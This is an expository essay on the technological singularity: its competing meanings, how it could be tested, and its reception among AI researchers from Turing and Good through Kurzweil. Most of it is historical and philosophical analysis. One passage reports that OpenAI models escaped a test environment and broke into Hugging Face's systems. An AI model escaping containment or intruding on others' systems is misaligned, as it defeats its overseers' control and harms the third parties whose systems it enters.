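# The technological singularity as a philosophical question, and its reception among machine-learning researchers

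## What the singularity claim says and what would test it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence grows so fast, and so far past the human level, that no one can predict how human affairs will change. In 2026 the heads of some AI companies said it had begun. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Prominent researchers deny it. When Elon Musk made the same claim in November, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). The two sides have not agreed on a test that would settle the matter.

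### Three claims under one word

People use "singularity" for at least three different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, distinguished them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports his work. He gave each claim a modest core and a strong version.

*Accelerating change* concerns technology in general. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge the future by the last few decades will expect too little change. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which can be used to predict when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky names the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

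The *event horizon* sense of "singularity" is named after the boundary around a black hole, past which no outside observer can see. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction author who popularized the word, used it in this sense. On this view, humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and the future will become different in kind once technology produces cleverer ones. In the strong version, nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as clever. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, since you must play at its level to know where it will move. The example also shows a weakness of the strong version, because someone who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict, with some confidence, that it will beat them.

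The *intelligence explosion* is a mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. He argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. In Yudkowsky's strong version, the process runs like a nuclear chain reaction, at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, until it reaches physical limits.

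Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, while their strong versions tend to contradict each other. For example, someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that prediction is still possible after that arrival, which contradicts the strong event horizon claim. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim.

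Press coverage of Altman's remark shows how easily the senses are confused, so that people can argue about the singularity without actually disagreeing. ABC News explained the remark as referring to a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, the explosion sense. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) explained it as referring to the point past which people can no longer reliably predict or control progress, the horizon sense.

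### What the careful accounts share

Despite this variety, Amnon Eden concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that the word has a definite meaning. He found that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by mid-century combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Eden, of the London think tank Sapience Project, had run two conference tracks on the subject and co-edited a volume of essays with rebuttals from critics.

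Acceleration means that some quantity grows at a rising rate. The quantity is intelligence for Good, computations per second per dollar for Kurzweil, and economic output for the economist Robin Hanson. Eden uses "discontinuity" to mean a turning point in human history, which might take a few hours or several decades. Superintelligence is the level at which ordinary measures of intellect, such as IQ, stop being informative.

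Someone can accept some components of the claim and reject others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden counts among the strongest critics, accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence to emerge. He rejects only the discontinuity, arguing that on a cosmic scale the step need be no more important than the earlier appearances of complex systems. A graph that bends upwards is therefore not yet evidence for a singularity, and on Chaisson's view a superintelligent machine would not be either.

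Eden also found that writers use "singularity" for two scenarios. Machines become superintelligent in one, while in the other people do, by merging their biology with technology, and their descendants overcome disease and ageing. Writers tend to describe the machine scenario as a threat and the human one as salvation, so a reader who confuses them will find the literature absurd. Machine-learning researchers have argued almost entirely about the machine scenario.

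*Superintelligence* here means a machine far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The main surveys of AI researchers define *human-level machine intelligence* more exactly, as machines that do every task at least as well and as cheaply as human workers. LeCun's point about driving counts directly against human-level machine intelligence, since people drive for wages. Whether it also counts against superintelligence depends on whether one considers driving an intellectual task.

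Companies and journalists more often speak of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a looser term for AI of roughly human ability across many fields. It has no agreed threshold, though some people have proposed one. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks that an AGI should do at least as well as the best human experts, among them writing screenplays of Oscar quality and legal briefs without invented cases, as reported in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Even a machine that passed all ten would only have reached a level. A singularity is what some people expect to follow. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, could consistently say in March 2026 that AGI had in effect arrived, and later dismiss talk of the singularity as "made up", a remark quoted in The Week's *Have we reached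 the AI singularity?*

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each gain helps to produce the next. There are many intermediate cases between a programmer who uses an AI tool and a laboratory with no people in it. Altman, in a 2025 essay, wrote of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with no human help. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, oversimplifies by treating recursive self-improvement as a clear threshold that one can in principle check.

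Yudkowsky's condition for an intelligence explosion is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If *k* is that average, one initial gain leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … gains. If *k* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *k*) and the process dies out. A *k* of 0.5 doubles the initial gain, and a *k* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If *k* stays above 1, each round is larger than the one before, and the total grows until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips, brings *k* down. Recursive self-improvement occurs at any *k* above zero, so AI could help to build better AI for decades, at great profit, without an explosion if *k* stays below 1. Even with *k* above 1, an explosion could be slow, because the sum doesn't specify how long each round takes.

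### Whether it will happen and whether it would be dangerous

In films, machines become conscious and then attack people, which merges the question of machine consciousness with the question of danger. Eden complains that critics often refute this film version, which most serious authors also reject. Those authors worry instead that a superintelligent system might harm people through indifference while pursuing some other goal, much as builders destroy an anthill in the path of a motorway.

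*The Singularity* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, states a separate thesis for each question. The explosion thesis is that each AI will create a more intelligent successor, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. The unfriendliness thesis is that AI above the human level will very probably have goals opposed to ours, or act against our goals. One can hold either without the other. Altman expects a singularity and thinks it will be "hugely positive". Conversely, AI that surpassed people and then stopped improving could still do much of the harm that pessimists fear. *The Singularity* adds that a machine with no general intelligence would be bad enough if it were particularly good at killing.

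Evidence for one thesis need not support the other. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shivam reports that James Barrat, an author who has long warned of the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman that the singularity had come, citing the break-in. The incident is direct evidence about whether people can keep such systems under control, but almost none about whether the systems can design better successors.

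### What it means to test a forecast

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. "All swans are white" meets this standard because one black swan would refute it. "Somewhere there is a golden swan" does not, because although one sighting would prove it, no search could rule out a golden swan somewhere no one has looked.

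"There will be a singularity" has the same form as "there is a golden swan somewhere", which no number of searched lakes can refute. *The Singularity* deliberately sets the date aside and, paraphrasing the philosopher David Chalmers, asks who cares whether superhuman AI is a decade, a hundred years or a thousand years away. That is a fair reason to think about the matter now, but without a date, no uneventful year or century could show the claim to be false. The opposite claim, that no singularity will ever happen, is falsifiable because one singularity would refute it. This makes the sceptic's claim better formed by Popper's standard, but not more probable.

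A date makes the singularity claim easier to test, but it is of little use if the event is vague. Vinge predicted a singularity between 2005 and 2030, according to the essay *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). If people still run their affairs much as they do now when 2031 begins, the prediction has failed. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), describe the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation before the middle of the century. The deadline is clear enough, but honest people could disagree in 2050 about whether the change had been radical. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that anyone could recognise a singularity except in hindsight.

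Many current claims combine a part that could be proved wrong by a certain date with a part that could not. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out three: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically very soon after that. He notes that each combines a view of AI's direction with a view of its speed and scale. A decade of slow progress would refute the views about speed but not the views about direction.

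Few forecasts of any kind meet Popper's strict standard. Under a weaker one, which philosophers call Bayesian, evidence only has to raise or lower a claim's probability, not prove or refute it. You multiply your earlier odds by the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose you give an intelligence explosion a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. You then see something three times as probable if an explosion is coming as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 9, and the probability 25%. If the observation had been equally probable either way, your estimate should have stayed at 10%, however spectacular the event.

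By this standard, even the undated claim can be tested, provided its holder commits to some spread of dates. If someone gives a singularity an even chance of ever happening, and spreads the possible dates evenly over the next fifty years, then twenty-five years without one should lower her probability from 50% to 33%. If she spreads the dates over a thousand years, the same period lowers it only to about 49%. The wider spread is legitimate, but it gives a singularity little chance of happening in the first twenty-five years, so its absence then is only weak evidence against the claim.

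Forecasters increasingly state their dated claims as probabilities too. In the November 2026 post *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a probability not far below one half that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. If it doesn't arrive that year, that won't refute him. It would count more against someone who had said 90%, and a long record of such forecasts would show whose probabilities to trust. But a singularity would happen at most once, so forecasters can build a record only on the steps leading to it.

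Even a clear, well-checked result can leave the probabilities in dispute. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about where the zeros of a certain function lie. The proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Yudkowsky, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), took it as a grave warning. He conceded that with earlier results one could ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. But people had named this problem in advance as a sign of dangerously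 advanced AI, and he expected the same methods to work on anything with a definite test, including building better AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* also sets out the opposite possibility, that the ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

Everyone in this dispute accepts the proof, but they disagree about how likely such a proof would have been if no intelligence explosion were coming. Yudkowsky pointed out that a week earlier, forecasters did not expect a solution until around 2035. The surprise shows that they were wrong about AI in some way, but it is evidence for an explosion only to the extent that the proof was more likely if one were coming than if not.

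Judging that requires knowing how these systems work and where they fail, so the opinion of the people who build them carries weight. The machine-learning community consists of the researchers who publish at the main AI and machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, or who build such systems in laboratories. Chalmers, Vinge, Yudkowsky, Altman and Musk are outside it, though Altman and Musk employ many of its members. The community includes LeCun and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who rejects Altman's claim, but also Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in May 2026 placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

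## 1950 to 1993: insiders speculate and the field learns caution

In the 1950s, some of the mathematicians who had helped develop the first computers, including Alan Turing, suggested that machines would overtake their makers. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) dismissed the question of whether machines can think as too meaningless to discuss. It replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Because the forecast gave a date, a machine size and a pass mark, anyone could check it in 2000. Turing defended making it in public, writing that conjectures suggest useful lines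 of research and do no harm if their author keeps them apart from proved facts.

Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He expected that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people would then have to expect the machines to take control. He was much vaguer about when this would happen than about when a machine could pass as a person in a short conversation, for which he allowed fifty years. He thought the prospect of machines taking control "remote" but "not astronomically remote", as quoted in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), and if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

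The word "singularity" goes back to John von Neumann, another founder of computing, but only at second hand. In the memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his friend for 25 years, recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing von Neumann after his death, and he told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline (Ulam, 1957). The sentence about the singularity doesn't mention intelligent machines, and Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. The memoir is therefore poor evidence that von Neumann foresaw an intelligence explosion.

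### Good's argument and its missing premise

I. J. Good did foresee one, and he put the idea to engineers and computer scientists. He outlined it in a 1959 lecture at IBM's research centre, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, and again in a 1962 essay. The version that people still quote is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks he had given at conferences, including one for electrical engineers. The argument takes three sentences, which come apart into five steps:

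1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

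Good's conclusion that the machine could design better ones is sound. If people designed it, and it designs better than any person, it should be able to improve on itself, and its successor should be able to do the same. But each machine can be better than the last without causing an intelligence explosion. If every gain is half the size of the one before it, a *k* of 0.5 in Yudkowsky's terms, improvement levels off even though every machine designs a better one. Each improvement might also take longer than the last. To conclude that an explosion would follow, Good needed a premise about how much each gain in design ability adds to the next machine, and how quickly.

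Good never stated the premise his argument needed. In 1959 he said that an explosion would "clearly" occur once a good enough machine was at work on its successor. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he used the word "unquestionably" and added a note defining "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition is modest, since a single large jump in the pace of research would satisfy it. At the same point in his 1965 argument, he only cited three other works. The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the missing premise.

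Good argued more carefully that ultraintelligence could be reached at all. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He reasoned in his 1962 essay that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million of them were spent in human form. The hard part should therefore be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would follow at many times the expense, and a baby Newton's for a small percentage more. This is some reason to think that a genius's intelligence is not much harder to build than an ordinary person's, but it doesn't show how hard it would be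 to go beyond Newton.

He also answered two objections to the explosion itself. The first was that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He replied that it could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. The second was that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He admitted this was possible but thought it "odds on" that there was none. An editor of the 1962 volume raised a harder objection in a note below the essay, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make appreciable progress. If building better minds is one of those problems, the explosion fails. The 1965 argument contains no answer to this objection.

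Good speculated without apology because he thought a new endeavour needs the most speculation at the start. Some of his guesses were good, such as that the first ultraintelligent machine would use a vast artificial neural network, learn by reinforcement and handle ordinary language well. His dates were bad, and Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, found that they kept changing. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about twenty years away. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the intelligence explosion, in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not before 2000, and by 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. These failures count against his judgement of how hard the first machine would be to build, but they do not affect his argument, which concerns only what would happen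 after someone had built it.

### How widespread the early optimism was

Several founders of AI made predictions as bold as Good's. Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, said in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would compose music that critics valued. A computer beat the reigning champion in a match forty years later. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Part of this confidence came from some early researchers' belief that a program that played chess well would contain the principles behind all intelligent behaviour.

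Muehlhauser read the best-known forecasts in context and found that two were weaker evidence of hype than their reputation suggests. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, and in some kinds of problem solving and personal service. His forecast probably falls short of human-level machine intelligence as the surveys define it, since their definition includes cost.

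The other forecast, attributed to Minsky in a 1970 *Life* magazine article, was that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, and "incalculable" powers within months of that. This would be the clearest endorsement of an intelligence explosion by any founder of AI, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The reporter made enough other mistakes, including calling Turing "Ronald", to make the denial credible.

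Most researchers in the field may never have shared the founders' hopes. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected systems at the adult human level within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty years, which meant after 2022. Some of the early hopes had already failed by the time of the survey, so the same people might have answered differently in 1960.

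Earlier evidence of doubt comes from fewer people. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. In 1963 he judged that the problem of machines cleverer than people was a long way off, if it ever arose. At a panel in 1961, the AI pioneer John McCarthy told John Pierce, an executive director of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's sceptical picture of computers was "almost completely false". Pierce said he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, with the right program, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Muehlhauser adds that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast, and that doubters may have had less reason to write one. If so, the field was less optimistic than its publications suggest.

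The most thorough critic was an outsider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the methods of the time in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus's criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, but concedes that this is easier to see fifty years later. AI researchers seldom replied, and often misrepresented him when they did. The philosopher was the sceptic in this dispute, the reverse of the later one about the singularity.

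### The cuts and the retreat to narrow problems

Funders began to lose patience before most of the forecast dates had arrived. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text or was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what simple neural networks can do. Funding for neural networks, the approach Good had favored, soon dwindled to almost nothing. The British government relied on a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill when it decided to end support for AI research at all but two universities. The US military's research agency, DARPA, cut its AI funding at about the same time.

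Some histories call this the first AI winter, when AI's funding and reputation collapsed after promises were not kept. But Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of practical applications kept total funding up while basic research struggled. The histories that Muehlhauser read agree that by the mid-1970s at the latest, most researchers were coming to see how hard human-level machine intelligence would be and had grown wary of predicting it.

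According to Nilsson, the field also turned in the 1970s from general problem solvers to programs with expertise in one area, partly because building general systems had proved "very hard". These *expert systems* applied specialists' knowledge to a narrow job, and customers could measure whether they worked. One, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser concludes that this second wave of hype was mostly about useful narrow products, with little expectation of human-level machines.

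But older researchers distrusted it. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money had been hard to get, AI researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he feared another disappointment. Two years later Drew McDermott opened a panel of senior researchers by warning of an "AI winter", which they could prevent only "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public". McDermott had written in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Researchers in such a field had good reason to avoid talk of superhuman machines, whether or not they accepted Good's argument. The slump came anyway at the end of the decade, when the market for expert systems collapsed.

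Many people in machine learning also avoided the name "AI". "Machine learning" described their work and was not associated with AI's earlier promises. Their field had its own journal from 1986, and they increasingly compared methods by error rates on shared data sets, so that a rival or a sceptical funder could check the result. This caution served them well, but it left nobody in the field responsible for asking where the work was heading. A later search for published forecasts of human-level machine intelligence found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on trends in computing power. Muehlhauser knows of no survey of experts on the question between 1972 and 2005.

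### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, another insider, also wrote about the intelligence explosion in this quiet period, and he supplied the kind of premise that Good had left out. He had spent the whole summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth meeting, according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. He worked on the theory of how machines learn from data, and championed probability in AI during decades when it was unpopular, as Grace Solomonoff (2026) recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*.

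Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed milestones ending with a machine many times as capable as the whole computer science community. An earlier one was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. He reported that Simon and Allen Newell had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, though successful in several other areas, had not devised good rules of thumb for itself.

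His model begins later, when machines can do research as well as people and have become cheap enough to match the human computer science community in number. It follows two quantities. The size of the research community, people and machines together, is *c*. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*. Both equal 1 at the start, and two equations connect them:

- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. The community grows as fast as money buys new machine researchers. *R* is the yearly spending, as a fraction of what it costs at the start to match the whole human community.
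- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*. The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff sets *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of size 1 doubles the computing power per dollar every four years. A community of size 2 would do it in two years.

Together they give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Because of the *c*² term, once most of the researchers are machines, the community's growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of its size. This is *hyperbolic growth*, in which each doubling is quicker than the last. With *R* at 0.1, a community of ten times the original size would double in about seven months, then in three and a half, then in less than two. The whole infinite series of doublings would take about fourteen months, so the model reaches infinity on a definite date, which exponential growth, with its constant doubling time, never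 does.

Solomonoff calculated that if *R* is 1, this "infinity point" would come 4.62 years after the start. With *R* at 0.1 it would take 11.11 years, and with *R* at 0.01, 21.51 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold thus makes the wait less than five times as long. He guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would then have cost $100 billion, but only $100 million forty years later if prices kept halving every four years. Spending $10 million a year from that point makes *R* equal to 0.1, which puts the infinity point at around 2036. The software would have to exist by then, and he thought the general theory of problem solving it needed might take one to fifty years.

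The infinity depends on the second equation, in which twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, however much the field has already discovered. Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first, so the returns to research effort may fall. If each doubling of *x* also doubled the research needed for the next one, the right-hand side would be *Ac*/*x*, and growth would be exponential, with no infinity point. How these returns change as a field advances is a central question in modern growth models. Solomonoff also assumed that machine researchers start work as soon as someone pays for them, with no delay for building factories or running experiments.

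He did not take the infinity literally, writing that an infinity in science usually means the equations break down near that point. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. His only basis for expecting more such technologies was "a faith based on performance of the past". He settled for an estimate of at least hundredfold growth in those eleven years. He leaned towards optimism about returns. In an afterthought, he said he felt, without giving data, that a machine *n* times as large should be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts would communicate far better than human scientists do.

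### Vinge's dates and signs

Vernor Vinge dates his first printed statement about the singularity to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni* (*Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*). In 1993 he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Good had complained in 1965 that people seldom discussed the intelligence explosion outside science fiction. By 1993, Vinge thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel its effects, because they could no longer imagine a future beyond it.

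The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He thought it might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology, and he expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. His argument for an intelligence explosion went little further than Good's. He wrote that there seemed to be no reason why progress would not include still more intelligent beings, on a still shorter time scale, though falling returns to research effort would be a reason.

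Vinge based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but experts disagreed about how much hardware a mind needs. At a 1992 workshop, most participants expected machines to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believe, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that there might never be a singularity if this second minority was right.

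He also described the signs people should see as the event approached. Automation would take over higher and higher jobs, until truly productive work belonged to a small and shrinking elite. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon become commonplace. He had already seen this happening, with new ideas catching on in about eighteen months instead of decades, though he joked that his own imagination might just be failing with age. The final step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it. These signs are weak evidence of the event's approach, because cheaper computers and better communications would probably produce them even if no machine ever surpassed people.

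Vinge's signs that no singularity was coming are more useful. If it wasn't coming, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would "wake up", and the intellectual runaway would never start. Vinge thus told readers in 1993 what would count against his forecast and roughly when to look for it, which Good had not done.

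Few AI researchers took up the subject in the years that followed. Muehlhauser sorted a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level machine intelligence by who made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, all before 1971, and eighteen came from a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists about transhumanism and the singularity. He warns that the collection may be badly biased, because its compilers had ties to that circle and might have found quite different forecasts if they had known more people in machine learning.

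## 1999 to 2009: Kurzweil's curves and the first official response

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone else to bring the singularity to a mass audience. He had led the development of the first software that could read printed text in almost any typeface. In *The Singularity*, a 2001 piece on the website Edge, he recalled that he began modeling technology trends because most inventors fail through bad timing. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) became a best-seller and, according to the magazine piece *Kurzweil's law* (2001), revived a debate about machine intelligence that had languished for years. *The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005. Kurzweil offered charts, equations and a year, 2045, whereas Good had relied on a short argument and Vinge had given dates with little arithmetic behind them.

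### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2004) says that each stage of an evolutionary process yields more capable methods, which then help to create the next stage, so progress speeds up exponentially. He applies the law to both biology and technology. Evolution produced humans, humans produced technology, and humans now use each generation of technology to build the next.

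In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The figure follows from his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If you count each decade at its final rate, ten decades bring 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) years of progress, or 20,460. The sum is correct, but nobody has a unit for measuring the progress of technology as a whole.

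Some critics doubted that progress in general was accelerating. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. Nordmann, a philosopher of science born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change. At a 2007 conference Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the standard AI textbook, objected that global GDP had grown at a steady 1.6% a year for a century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied, according to *Reason* magazine (2007), that his projections mainly concerned information technology, and that GDP figures miss improvements in quality. An Apple II computer cost $2,275 in 1977,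 for example, and thirty years later a far more capable iMac cost half as much. This is a good answer about computers, but it gives up much of the law's generality, and unmeasured improvements in quality can't explain the steady trend in life expectancy.

Kurzweil used charts of milestones to argue that the acceleration extends through all of history. The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points, from the origin of life to the personal computer, lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

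People choose milestones after the fact and remember more of the recent ones, which can make history appear to accelerate. Suppose someone lists one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to a century ago. The gaps shrink tenfold each time and the points form a perfect line, whatever the events were. A scholar who made such a list in 1500 would have found history accelerating towards 1500. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil responded with fifteen lists, most of them by other people, which showed the same pattern. This is a fair reply to the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but the compilers all lived in the present and could have shared the same bias. Theodore Modis, a physicist who had collected such lists, thought the milestones fitted an S-shaped curve and expected the pace of change to slow.

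### Computing per dollar

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing, where progress can be measured in a definite unit. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 machines, from the equipment of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the late 1990s. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would form a straight line. By his figures, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend ran through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits.

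Even a record this good does not show how long the growth will last. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. The standard equation is *f* = 1/(1 + e^−*rt*), where *f* is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far and *r* is the initial growth rate. An exponential that starts the same way is e^*rt*, and the S-curve falls short of it by the fraction *f*. At 1% of the ceiling the two differ by 1%, which is too little to see in data as rough as Kurzweil's. The gap becomes obvious only when the plateau is near.

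Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over, so that computing advances through a series of S-curves. He was confident that computing would keep accelerating after Moore's law ended, since engineers could build with molecules. The four earlier changes of technology are some reason to expect another, but they are a small sample, and Solomonoff had called the same expectation a faith. Nordmann added that Moore's law had held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it, whereas other fields have no such plan. His example was devices that read signals from the brain, which sent 2 bits per minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected such devices to be as fast as speech by 2020, but they ignored how hard users had to concentrate to send each bit.

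Kurzweil also derived the curve from a small model, in a mathematical supplement that Kurzweil reprinted for the book's fifteenth anniversary. *V* is the power of computers and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build them:

- *V* = *c*₁*W*. Computers are as powerful as the knowledge behind them.
- d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. More powerful computers produce knowledge faster.

Together they give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, so *W* grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which produces the upward bend in his chart.

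Like Solomonoff's model, Kurzweil's leaves out diminishing returns to research effort. If each discovery took effort in proportion to existing knowledge, the right-hand side of the second equation would be *c*₂*V*/*W*, which is constant, and knowledge would grow linearly. Kurzweil considered his first equation cautious, because inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. His equations do not settle which tendency is stronger, so that has to be measured.

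Kurzweil's curve has a rising growth rate but, unlike Solomonoff's, no infinity point, so he had to find his date for the singularity in some other way. The AI researcher Toby Walsh notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that many proponents of a singularity likewise argue only for exponential growth.

### From computing power to 2045

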